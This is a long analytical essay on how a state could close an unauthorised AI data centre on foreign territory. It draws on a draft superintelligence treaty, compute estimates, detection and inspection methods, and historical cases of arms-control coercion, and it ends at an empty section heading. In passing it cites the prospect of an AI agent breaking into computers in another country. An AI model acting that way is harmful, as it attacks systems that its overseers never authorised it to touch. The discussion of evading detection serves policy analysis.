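# Closing an unauthorised AI compute facility on another state's territory: diplomatic pressure, forced inspection and their consequences

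## The facility, the agreement it would break, and the states involved

An unauthorised artificial intelligence (AI) compute facility is a data centre that breaks an international limit on AI. It may hold more AI chips than states have agreed to leave outside monitoring, or its operators may use the chips to train models that states have agreed not to build. If the facility is in another country, the state that wants it closed (the acting state) cannot simply send its own police. It can ask the government of the territory (the host state) to let inspectors in, and it can offer that government something or threaten to take something away. It can also enter the facility by force or destroy the machines from a distance.

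No agreement of this kind is in force, but researchers have drafted some, and governments have faced much the same choice over nuclear and chemical plants, so there is plenty to reason from.

The drafts limit computing because the amount used to train an AI model is a rough guide to how capable it can become, and because outsiders can count chips much more easily than they can track ideas. Training involves an enormous number of small calculations that adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Engineers count these calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Large training runs take thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few manufacturers.

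### Why a state would want it closed

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a long and detailed draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Members of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, published it in November 2025. The treaty defines superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

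Their case for acting against a rogue site is that nobody knows how to give such a system aims that are safe for people, and that a single one, built anywhere, would endanger everyone. A halt that binds only the cautious countries would therefore fail. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a joint US-Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. On this view, a large facility in a third country concerns every country.

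A government could reach the same conclusion without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues also list the risks of large cyberattacks, new biological weapons, and AI capabilities that weaken strategic deterrence and so tempt states to strike first. Each party to the agreement also restricts its own developers on the understanding that the others do the same, so a government that sees a large site operating unchecked has reason to question why its own chips should be inspected.

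The host can reasonably reply that none of this shows that this particular site is dangerous. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. They also count between 50 and 100 models whose training had already exceeded their draft's limit by mid-2025. A training run just over that limit would probably produce a model similar to ones that anyone can already download. The site may not be training models at all. Its operators may be running existing models for paying customers, which would break the limit on unmonitored chips but add nothing to what AI can do. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is an attempt at superintelligence, whatever the developer claims. The acting state therefore doesn't have to prove intent, but a sceptical third government may well want more than a presumption before it joins an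 embargo, let alone a raid.

### The limits in the draft

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are allowed under supervision if the state reports them beforehand and gives access to the code and data, and if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve them in writing. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers may train without restriction. Further training of a finished model has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, because many models from before the agreement already exceed the main limit and are free to download. Nobody can recall these models, but a treaty might still stop people from improving them much.

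Scher and colleagues call their numerical limits guesses. They would rather limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the amount of computation used in training instead.

A limit on training is hard to enforce if nobody can see the training happen, so the agreement also regulates chips. It measures them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be kept in a facility that the state has declared and that outsiders monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would break the rule by accident. Splitting the chips among several buildings does not avoid the rule, because the definition of a group also covers chips that share fast connections or work together on one task. Parties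 have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find all such groups, move them into declared sites and register them.

The highest body is an Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China. Both must consent to its decisions. Governments outside the agreement get no access to large quantities of unsupervised AI chips, and the parties promise to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures to prevent dangerous AI development in those countries. A host that never joined has broken no promise, so the legal position against it is weaker. The draft also provides for short-notice inspections, withdrawal and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack ("protective actions").

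### What exists in December 2026

No treaty caps AI training or the number of AI chips a state may hold. There is only a voluntary accord among American companies and a good deal of discussion between governments.

President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agree to monitor their own models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside evaluator and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or agreed way of testing. The terms do not limit the size of a data centre or bind any foreign government.

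American and Chinese officials have been talking about AI on and off since 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the paper that Beijing naturally regards American proposals for limits as a trap. But the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

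At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. It was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two sides also agreed on a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected notices about incidents such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, but did not expect talks on comprehensive rules. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by VOA, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

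Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details of the guardrails or of when negotiations would start. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. China's account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for cooperation on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. None of this concerns the number of chips anyone may own. During the same trip Trump opposed "any form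 of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Britain wants a broader agreement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes the G20 group of large economies will adopt a "Manchester Compact" at a summit on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his aims as human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit. The compact's form is undecided, and it would need American and Chinese assent, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which cites reporting by Politico.

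A government that discovered a suspicious data centre abroad today could accuse the host of recklessness, but not of breaking a commitment on computing. The rest of this analysis assumes that limits similar to MIRI's are in force.

### A site of 20,000 chips

Suppose the facility holds 20,000 H100-equivalents, 1,250 times the amount the draft agreement allows anyone to keep unmonitored. At the 2025 price of an H100, the chips alone would cost around $625 million. A medium-sized state or a large company could easily afford that, but a hobbyist could not.

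An H100 performs close to 10^15 FLOP per second on paper. In a real training run chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so suppose that 40% of the capacity does useful work. The site then delivers

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

Dividing a training total by that rate gives the time needed to reach that total. The table compares the site with the largest group of chips that the draft leaves unmonitored.

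| Training total | Place in the draft | 16 chips | 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | monitoring begins | 18 days | 21 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | ceiling for further training of an existing model | 6 months | 3.5 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | ceiling for new training | 5 years | 35 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | a hundred times the ceiling | about 500 years | 145 days |

(Scher and colleagues give around one week for 16 chips to reach 10^22 FLOP. That holds only if the chips run at nearly full capacity.)

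The column for 16 chips shows that a group that small would need five years to train one illegal model, which is why the draft can leave small groups alone. The site in the other column passes the legal limit in a day and a half, too quickly for any pressure that begins after the run starts to prevent it. But a run of that size is not the main worry. DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the draft's figure, which this site could complete in six days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the site nearly five months, which leaves time for negotiation and perhaps for sanctions to begin to hurt. How much time the acting state has depends on when it notices the run and how much training it thinks it can tolerate.

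Assuming each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, the site draws about 28 megawatts around the clock. Newer chips do more arithmetic for the same power, so a modern site of equal capacity could draw less.

### Why the site gets smaller every year

The facility that a violator needs keeps shrinking, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less arithmetic. Scher and colleagues use a threefold reduction each year, a rate they take from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, work that needs 20,000 chips today would need about 740 in three years. Those chips would draw about one megawatt and fit in an inconspicuous building.

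The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly five to fourteen months. This means it falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. Across that interval, a site equivalent to one with 20,000 chips today might need between 140 and 3,400 chips after three years. Sixteen chips, the draft's unmonitored allowance, could do what 20,000 do now in nearly seven years on the central estimate, with a range of about four to twelve years.

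Even that range probably understates the uncertainty. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, using models up to 2023, and developers have since put much more effort into other methods, such as letting a model work longer on each problem. The average rate of progress also hides sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the arithmetic needed by a factor of about seven, equal to some two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore restricts research on training methods as well as chips. The 20,000-chip site will remain a fair example of the problem for a long time if that restriction works. If methods keep improving anyway, the chip limit will have to fall and inspectors will have to search for ever smaller buildings.

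### Whose territory it is

The problem a facility poses depends on which country hosts it. Suppose first that the host is an ally of the acting state and depends on it for defence, chips or trade. The acting state has plenty of leverage, meaning things it can give or withhold that the host values more than the facility, but it wants to close the facility without losing the ally.

A non-aligned host owes less to the state demanding closure than an ally would. It can often buy from other suppliers, and it may have a patron, a stronger state that protects or supplies it and does not want it bullied. Pressuring the host then partly means negotiating with that patron.

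If the host is a nuclear-armed rival, attacking the site risks a war that could kill more people than the acting state hopes to save. The treaty may not get inspectors into the site either. In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request), and it acts only by consensus. China and the United States both have seats on the council, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

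Taiwan is hard to classify because it makes most of the world's AI chips, relies on American support, and is claimed by Beijing as Chinese territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts under a three-way deal with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency even though it is outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A facility's users may also be in another country, and the host state might know little about what they are training. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the changes cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

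How much a host government is to blame depends partly on its role. It may run the facility itself, through its army or a state laboratory. It may tolerate a company's facility, perhaps because it likes the investment. Or it may not know the facility exists. The draft agreement's duties cover all three cases, though not equally well. Each party promises not to conduct illegal training or permit it, so a government that runs the facility or knowingly tolerates it is clearly in breach. Each party also promises to ensure that every large group of chips in its jurisdiction is in a declared facility. Read strictly, this puts even a government that did not know at fault, though few would think it deserves the same treatment.

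Once another government has told the host state where the facility is, the host can no longer claim ignorance. Under the draft agreement, a party that discovers an illegal run must report it and halt it. A government that did not know about the site can now show this by closing it promptly. If it finds reasons to delay, it is now tolerating the site and may have been doing so all along. Telling the host is therefore an easy way to test whether it tolerates the site, but it also warns a government that does.

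### Pressure, coercion and force

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. A state using brute force takes or destroys what it wants, and its success depends mostly on its own strength and skill. Coercion instead means persuading an opponent to give way by threatening harm that the opponent can still avoid. A state that has already imposed every sanction it can think of, and would keep them whatever the host did, has given the host no reason to switch anything off.

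Commandos who smash 20,000 chips are using brute force, whereas a trade embargo that ends on the day the site closes is coercion. Bombing can be either. A limited strike on the site's power supply, with a warning that the computer halls will be next, is coercion. The government's aim matters because a strike that destroys its target can still fail as coercion if the host rebuilds.

Schelling also distinguished deterrence, which stops someone from starting an action, from what he called compellence, which makes someone act or stop an action already under way. A deterring state announces what it will do and waits, and nothing happens if the threat works. A compelling state has to set a deadline, or the host can stall indefinitely, and it has to convince the host that giving in will end the matter rather than invite the next demand. The host must also back down in public. For these reasons strategists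 generally consider compellence harder, and closing a facility that already exists requires it. Deterrence is useful before construction begins, and again after the facility closes, when the host considers rebuilding. Scher and colleagues hope their rule on declared sites will provide some deterrence, because chips gathered in known places are easier to disable, and a government that expects to lose them may not bother to cheat.

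Diplomatic pressure here means any attempt to change the host's decision through talks, inducements, or threatened or actual losses short of force. It includes sanctions but not air strikes. Because it aims to change a decision, it suits a host that runs or tolerates the site. A host that does not know about the site needs information, and possibly technical help, more than threats.

Forced inspection means that inspectors get in because of a threat of force, or behind soldiers. Under Schelling's distinction, it can be either coercion or brute force. If the host opens the gate because it fears an attack, the acting state has coerced it, and the inspectors still depend on the host's staff to show them round. If troops break the gate down, the acting state has used brute force, and the inspectors will have to make sense of what they find without the staff's help.

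## Evidence and inspection by consent

The acting state first needs reason to believe that a site exists and breaks the rules. It can learn a fair amount from abroad, because computing on this scale takes up space and uses a lot of electricity.

### Images and electricity

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs rows of cooling equipment and usually its own substation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies the cooling equipment as the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other big buildings. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that commercial satellites can photograph objects less than a metre across and that infrared cameras can detect the heat. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what governments tell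 it about their nuclear plants and to plan its visits.

Satellites can reliably reveal sites as small as about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The example site, at 28 megawatts, is well above that. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite a 2023 estimate of only about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. There must be more by now, but an intelligence agency could still check each one.

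A picture of a data centre doesn't prove a violation. Ordinary servers that store files or process payments need cooling too, and aluminium smelters and desalination plants have equally heavy power lines. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly refitted one as a data centre.

Analysts who can measure a site's electricity use can estimate how many AI chips it holds, provided that the chips use all the power. A month at the example site's consumption would allow about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training, twenty times the draft's ceiling. But the chips could have spent that month answering customers' questions with an old model, so electricity data give only an upper limit on how much training took place. Wasil and colleagues consider the method coarse and think it may catch only large violations.

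The margin above 10 megawatts is also smaller than it seems. If the computing needed for a given model keeps falling to a third of its previous level each year, a site built about eleven months later could match the same training capability with less than 10 megawatts. (The range of estimates given earlier puts this at between seven months and almost two years.) Scher and Thiergart add that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, which would shorten the eleven months to eight. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden computing to fail before other parts of enforcement. Tracking new chips as they leave the factory and monitoring chips that states have already declared should remain effective for longer.

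### Records and informants

Sales records work for a facility of any size, because a few companies make nearly all the chips and somebody has to buy them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Working outside government, it found the buildings for only 15% of the total. It attributed 1.12 million of the chips it could not trace to a company to China. The remaining 3.4 million, roughly, belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. The example site needs only 0.1% of the world's chips, so its chips could easily be among these.

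A government could find out more than Epoch AI by ordering manufacturers and distributors to disclose their records. Customs data might show large numbers of chips entering a country that has declared no site to house them, and banks can report unusual purchases. But investigators can follow the records only as far as the last buyer who kept them honestly. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for 5 to 50 sites like the example.

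Informants can reveal what the chips are for, which images and invoices can't. Even a secretive project employs cooling technicians, electricians and researchers, some of whom may dislike what they are helping to build. The draft promises informants and their families asylum, but not money, and makes retaliation against them a breach of the agreement. Wasil and colleagues favour paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties their information brings in. Three people shared $83 million after reporting the bank Merrill Lynch for misusing customers' funds. Scher and colleagues worry that governments would see such payments as bribing their citizens to defect.

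An appendix to the draft rates how useful each method of international checking is for finding sites of different sizes. The last column of the table gives the smallest of those sizes at which the appendix rates the method very useful.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | Smallest site, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | a building with the cooling and power supply of a data centre | what kind of chips are inside | 10,000 |
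| Electricity use | the site's approximate size | whether the chips train models or run them | 10,000 |
| Sales records | who bought chips, and how many | where the chips are now | 16 |
| Informants | location, ownership and purpose | whether the informant is right | 16 |
| On-site inspection | the number and type of chips, and how they connect | what they computed before the visit | 100 |

Under the appendix's schedule, monitoring of every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents begins on the day the agreement takes effect. That is optimistic, but if the schedule held even roughly, an undeclared site of 20,000 chips found a year later would be hard to explain as a paperwork oversight.

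Several kinds of evidence together might well convince the acting state's own intelligence agencies. Convincing anyone else is harder, because publishing an informant's account may expose the informant, and foreign governments remember the mistaken American claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. Inspectors whom both sides accept can settle the matter more publicly.

### The procedure in MIRI's draft

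Under the draft, a party with a concern notifies the suspected party, the agreement's Director-General and the Executive Council. The suspected party has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining party can ask the council for a challenge inspection, which both council members, the United States and China, must approve. A party with credible information can also go to the council directly.

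The host then has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the complaining party must both approve the inspectors, who give the council only information relevant to the agreement. No party has to accept more than 20 of these visits a year, unless the council changes the number.

Suppose that the example site starts a training run at the moment the complaint arrives.

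| Stage | Time since the complaint | Training done by then |
|---|---|---|
| Host must acknowledge the complaint | 36 hours | 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Host must explain itself | 5 days | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Inspectors enter, if the council agrees at once | 6 days | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Inspectors enter, if the council takes a month | 36 days | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

The run passes the 10^24 ceiling an hour before the host has to acknowledge the complaint and several days before it has to explain anything.

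The delay hardly matters for the rule on chips. Twenty thousand H100s fill about 2,500 eight-chip servers, which the host could not easily truck away while foreign officials watched the gate, so inspectors who arrived on the sixth day would still find the breach. They could also interrupt a large training run, since six days is only 4% of the time the site needs for 10^26 FLOP. If a run had already finished, they could not undo it, because a trained model is a file and its owners may have copied it elsewhere.

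The larger gap is that the draft sets no deadline for the council's own decision. Scher and colleagues say they kept the other deadlines short, hoping parties would wait for a ruling before resorting to sabotage or attack. A month without a decision would make parties less willing to wait. Council members also don't have to defend a refusal, because a proposal without consensus lapses. The two members, the United States and China, can therefore protect a host state that is their ally or client as easily as they can protect themselves, just by not acting.

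### Why nobody uses challenge inspections against chemical weapons

Scher and colleagues took the idea of a challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned such weapons since 1997, but reversed its most important rule. Under the Convention's *Article IX*, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. The council may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state may vote.

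The timetable is also tight. The accuser may first ask for an explanation, which the accused must give within ten days, but the accuser doesn't have to wait for it. Once the treaty organisation's Director-General has checked that a request is in order, the host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. An annex to the treaty then lets the host dispute the boundary of the site. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave, and within 108 hours it must let the inspectors in. They have 84 hours inside unless the host agrees to more. Even with the minimum notice, a host that uses all the time it is allowed can keep inspectors out for about five days. That is much longer than the 24 hours in MIRI's draft, but the host can't use an ally on the council to keep them out permanently.

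MIRI's council has only two members, so it could not adopt the convention's rule unchanged. If the United States challenged a site in China, neither country could vote and the inspection would go ahead. If the United States challenged a site in a third country, China alone would decide whether the request was frivolous. Each power would also have to accept up to 20 surprise visits a year at its main rival's request. Perhaps neither would sign on those terms, but a larger council would at least make the rule workable.

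Despite these favourable rules, no member of the convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba made accusations about the American base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither requested an inspection. After the chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies responded with air strikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the sites they bombed. The Arms Control Association (2021), a Washington research group, was still urging members to set a precedent by requesting one.

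Governments rarely explain why they haven't requested an inspection, so the reasons are partly guesswork. The text of the convention suggests a few. An accuser has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal how it spies. If the inspectors find nothing, the council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and may consider making it pay some of the cost. The accused can publicise the clean report for years, even if it passed only by removing the evidence in time. It can also request an inspection of one of the accuser's sensitive sites in return. After almost three decades without a request, the first one would look hostile rather than routine.

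The unused power may still deter cheating, but nobody can show that it does. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow avoided this problem by making visits routine. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty. When both sides expect inspectors every month, a request for one more visit is not much of an accusation. The annual allowance of 20 visits in MIRI's draft could work the same way if the parties used it from the beginning, including at sites they did not strongly suspect.

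### What a host may keep covered

States accepted these inspections of chemical plants because the convention also includes managed access. The host must show enough to settle the suspicion, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Staff can clear papers from desks, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to showing whether banned substances are present. They can also limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. If the host refuses full access to an area, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way, and the final report records how far it cooperated.

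These methods don't suit data centres well. Inspectors at a chemical plant can let the operator cover a computer with a sheet because they don't need to see it, but inspectors at a data centre need to examine the computers.

Inspectors can easily establish a breach of the 16-chip rule by counting the chips, reading their model numbers and looking at the cables between them, without seeing any code. The cables also give a clue to the site's purpose, because with present methods training needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does. To establish what the chips actually computed, inspectors would need records of the work. Wasil and colleagues think this would probably require chips that log their own activity, but the owner of an unauthorised site has no reason to have installed them.

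### Kumchang-ri, 1998–2000

A host state has no duty to allow inspections if it hasn't joined the agreement, and it may refuse one even if it has. In either case, the acting state can try to negotiate a visit, as the United States did with North Korea over a mountain at Kumchang-ri.

In 1994 North Korea froze its plutonium programme under a deal with Washington called the Agreed Framework, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had detected thousands of people working on a huge underground construction project near the frozen plant at Yongbyon. Some analysts believed it would house a secret reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium, either of which would have broken the deal. The US Congress made further money for the oil shipments conditional on progress in resolving the suspicion, which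 put the freeze at risk.

North Korea denied that the site was nuclear, and at one point asked for $300 million to let Americans look at it. Washington refused to pay. In March 1999, after months of talks, the two governments agreed on a first visit in May, another a year later, and more if needed. The United States promised a step towards better political and economic relations. It also announced 100,000 tons of food aid and help with growing potatoes. American officials insisted that the aid was not payment for the visit, although the timing suggested otherwise. In 1993, North Korea had refused a special inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded.

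The American team found a large, unfinished and empty network of tunnels. The State Department reported in June 1999 that the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or under construction. The tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a reactor, though with substantial changes they might hold some nuclear facility. The department could not rule out that North Korea had intended another nuclear use for the site. A second team found in May 2000 that nothing had changed.

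Nine months passed between the newspaper report and the first visit, which was enough time to remove equipment. But the State Department relied heavily on the dimensions of the tunnels, which the builders could not easily have changed. Inspectors could learn from an emptied data centre in a similar way, since the cooling plant and the substation would probably remain after the servers had gone. The visits also did far less harm than the alternatives would have. A government that bombed Kumchang-ri on suspicion would have destroyed empty tunnels and probably ended the freeze on the real plutonium programme at Yongbyon.

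A reactor takes years to build, however, so Washington lost little by bargaining for nine months. In nine months the example site could do 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP of training. A government negotiating over a working data centre would have to ask for a temporary shutdown during the talks, which Washington never needed to do at Kumchang-ri. The American visits also cleared only one site. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of having a separate uranium enrichment programme, and North Korea later showed visitors an enrichment plant.

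### Assurance and secrecy

Some researchers hope that better technology will make inspections both more thorough and less intrusive. In a 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, Daley argues that these two aims conflict and that AI makes this worse.

The essay begins with a dispute from early 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so somebody would have to go and look. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Neither figure was the result of a scientific calculation. Each reflected how much doubt a government was willing to live with, and how much spying it feared. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. (The 20 visits in MIRI's draft are the same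 sort of number.)

Daley builds on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that reassures the inspecting state can also reveal weaknesses it would exploit in a war. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. A missile silo has one purpose and is visible from space, whereas a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large computing cluster is as conspicuous as a silo, but the same chips may serve a company's customers, its secret research and the host state's intelligence services. Inspectors checking whether a training run stayed below a limit might also learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing and where the bottlenecks are.

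According to Daley, AI software that helps inspectors spot a forbidden training run can also work out, from the same power readings, how often a laboratory runs experiments or when it is likely to finish a new model. The host also has to consider what a rival might extract from the stored data years later with better software. If the parties respond by sharing less, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand still more access. Daley concludes that improving one part of verification can make another worse. Daley proposes "filterability", which means that the inspected state should be able to confirm for itself what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but says it is conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a determined state.

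The most detailed technical reply is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that states check declared work with devices that both sides have vetted. Some would intercept the data passing between chips, and others would measure the site's power use. A small computer cluster that both sides guard could then rerun samples of the declared work and compare the results. The inspecting state should learn whether the declaration was true without obtaining the model, the data or the code. The paper adds security features inside the chips, and three methods that rely on people: informants, interviews and ordinary espionage. It finds a plausible way round every obstacle it identifies, but says that cheats could probably get past the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress.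 *If you can't trust, then verify* describes a similar draft scheme by a researcher named Cankaya, and says that many parts of the scheme need extensive work.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues more confidently that inspectors could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run if they worked alongside laboratory staff, questioned them and examined the equipment by hand. That may well be right, and such inspections need no new inventions. But they would give foreign officials the access that Daley expects governments to resist.

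All these replies mainly concern declared sites, where engineers can install the devices beforehand. An unauthorised site has no such devices, but inspectors have a simpler first task, which is to find out whether the building contains more than 16 H100-equivalents. Counting the chips reveals very little about anyone's research. It does reveal the size and location of the host's computing, which could be a serious matter if the building belongs to an army or an intelligence service. The draft partly allows for this by permitting more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. A host with legitimate secrets could therefore switch off any forbidden training run, declare the site late and accept monitoring on those terms, without showing anyone its code.

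## Pressure on an ally or a dependent state

If the host of the 20,000-chip site is an ally, the acting state can raise the matter privately and may never need to ask for inspectors. An ally that depends on the acting state has a lot to lose, and if the two governments keep their talks secret, the host's leaders can back down without the public retreat that makes compellence difficult.

### Why friends give way more easily

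Governments readily impose sanctions on adversaries, who rarely give in, and hesitate to use them on allies, who often do. The American political scientist Daniel Drezner calls this the sanctions paradox. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) traces it to what each side expects of the future.

Suppose that the facility is worth 10 to the host, in some unit, and that sanctions would cost it 12. A host that expects no further quarrels closes the facility, because that is cheaper by 2. A host that expects many more disputes with the same opponent also has to consider how giving in would weaken it in those disputes. If it values that damage at 5, closing the facility costs 15 and it would rather endure the sanctions. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

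A state will accept heavy losses to hurt an adversary, but it threatens an ally only when sanctions would do little harm to itself and great harm to the ally. Threats against allies are therefore rare but tend to be strong. Part of their success comes from governments choosing easy cases, which makes the evidence harder to interpret.

Drezner tested the theory statistically and, in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), added case studies of Russia's dealings with other former Soviet republics and of American efforts to stop nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula. Researchers cannot directly observe how much conflict a government expects, so these tests need a proxy, such as whether two states are allied. Records of sanctions also miss many successes. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions will concede when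 threatened, before they are imposed. If the threat was private, researchers may never hear of it.

A patron can also threaten to stop defending its ally. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, a study of West Germany's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969, concludes that a patron may have to make this threat, as well as promise protection, to keep an ally from acquiring nuclear weapons. The standard theory is that the promise is enough. West Germany could not have held off the Soviet Union alone, so it had to take any threat of abandonment seriously. But this is a single case, and West Germany was unusually exposed. It signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969, a few weeks after Willy Brandt became chancellor. Brandt was friendlier to the treaty than his predecessors, so it is hard to say how much the American threats contributed.

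In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) doubts that it makes sense to threaten to abandon an ally that seeks nuclear weapons. Allies usually start to want these weapons because they fear that their patron will leave, so the threat should make them want the weapons more. Lanoszka counts about thirty states that have at least considered acquiring nuclear weapons since 1945, and more than half were aligned with the United States. Lanoszka sees the ally's dependence on its patron for trade, finance and technology as a better source of leverage.

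### Deterring a state from starting

The best evidence that dependence matters comes from countries that never began a nuclear weapons programme. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that American sanctions seem to fail because the countries they deter go unnoticed. Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s by writing it into law, so a leader whose country relies on American trade and protection can foresee the punishment and decide not to start. Leaders who start anyway mostly have little to lose, so sanctions fail to stop them.

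Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile written around the time of the study. Miller also found that the more a country depended on the United States, the less likely it was to begin one. Most countries also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in those years, and the main exporters agreed to restrict sales of sensitive equipment, which could explain part of the fall in new programmes. Lanoszka objects that Washington pressured South Korea and Taiwan quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, and that other governments may not have learned much from it.

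In *Stopping the Bomb*, Miller uses case studies including Taiwan and Pakistan to explain how US pressure can make countries abandon nuclear weapons programmes they have already started. Still, a government that wants to keep its allies from building unauthorised data centres would do well to announce the penalty before they order the chips.

### South Korea, 1974–1976

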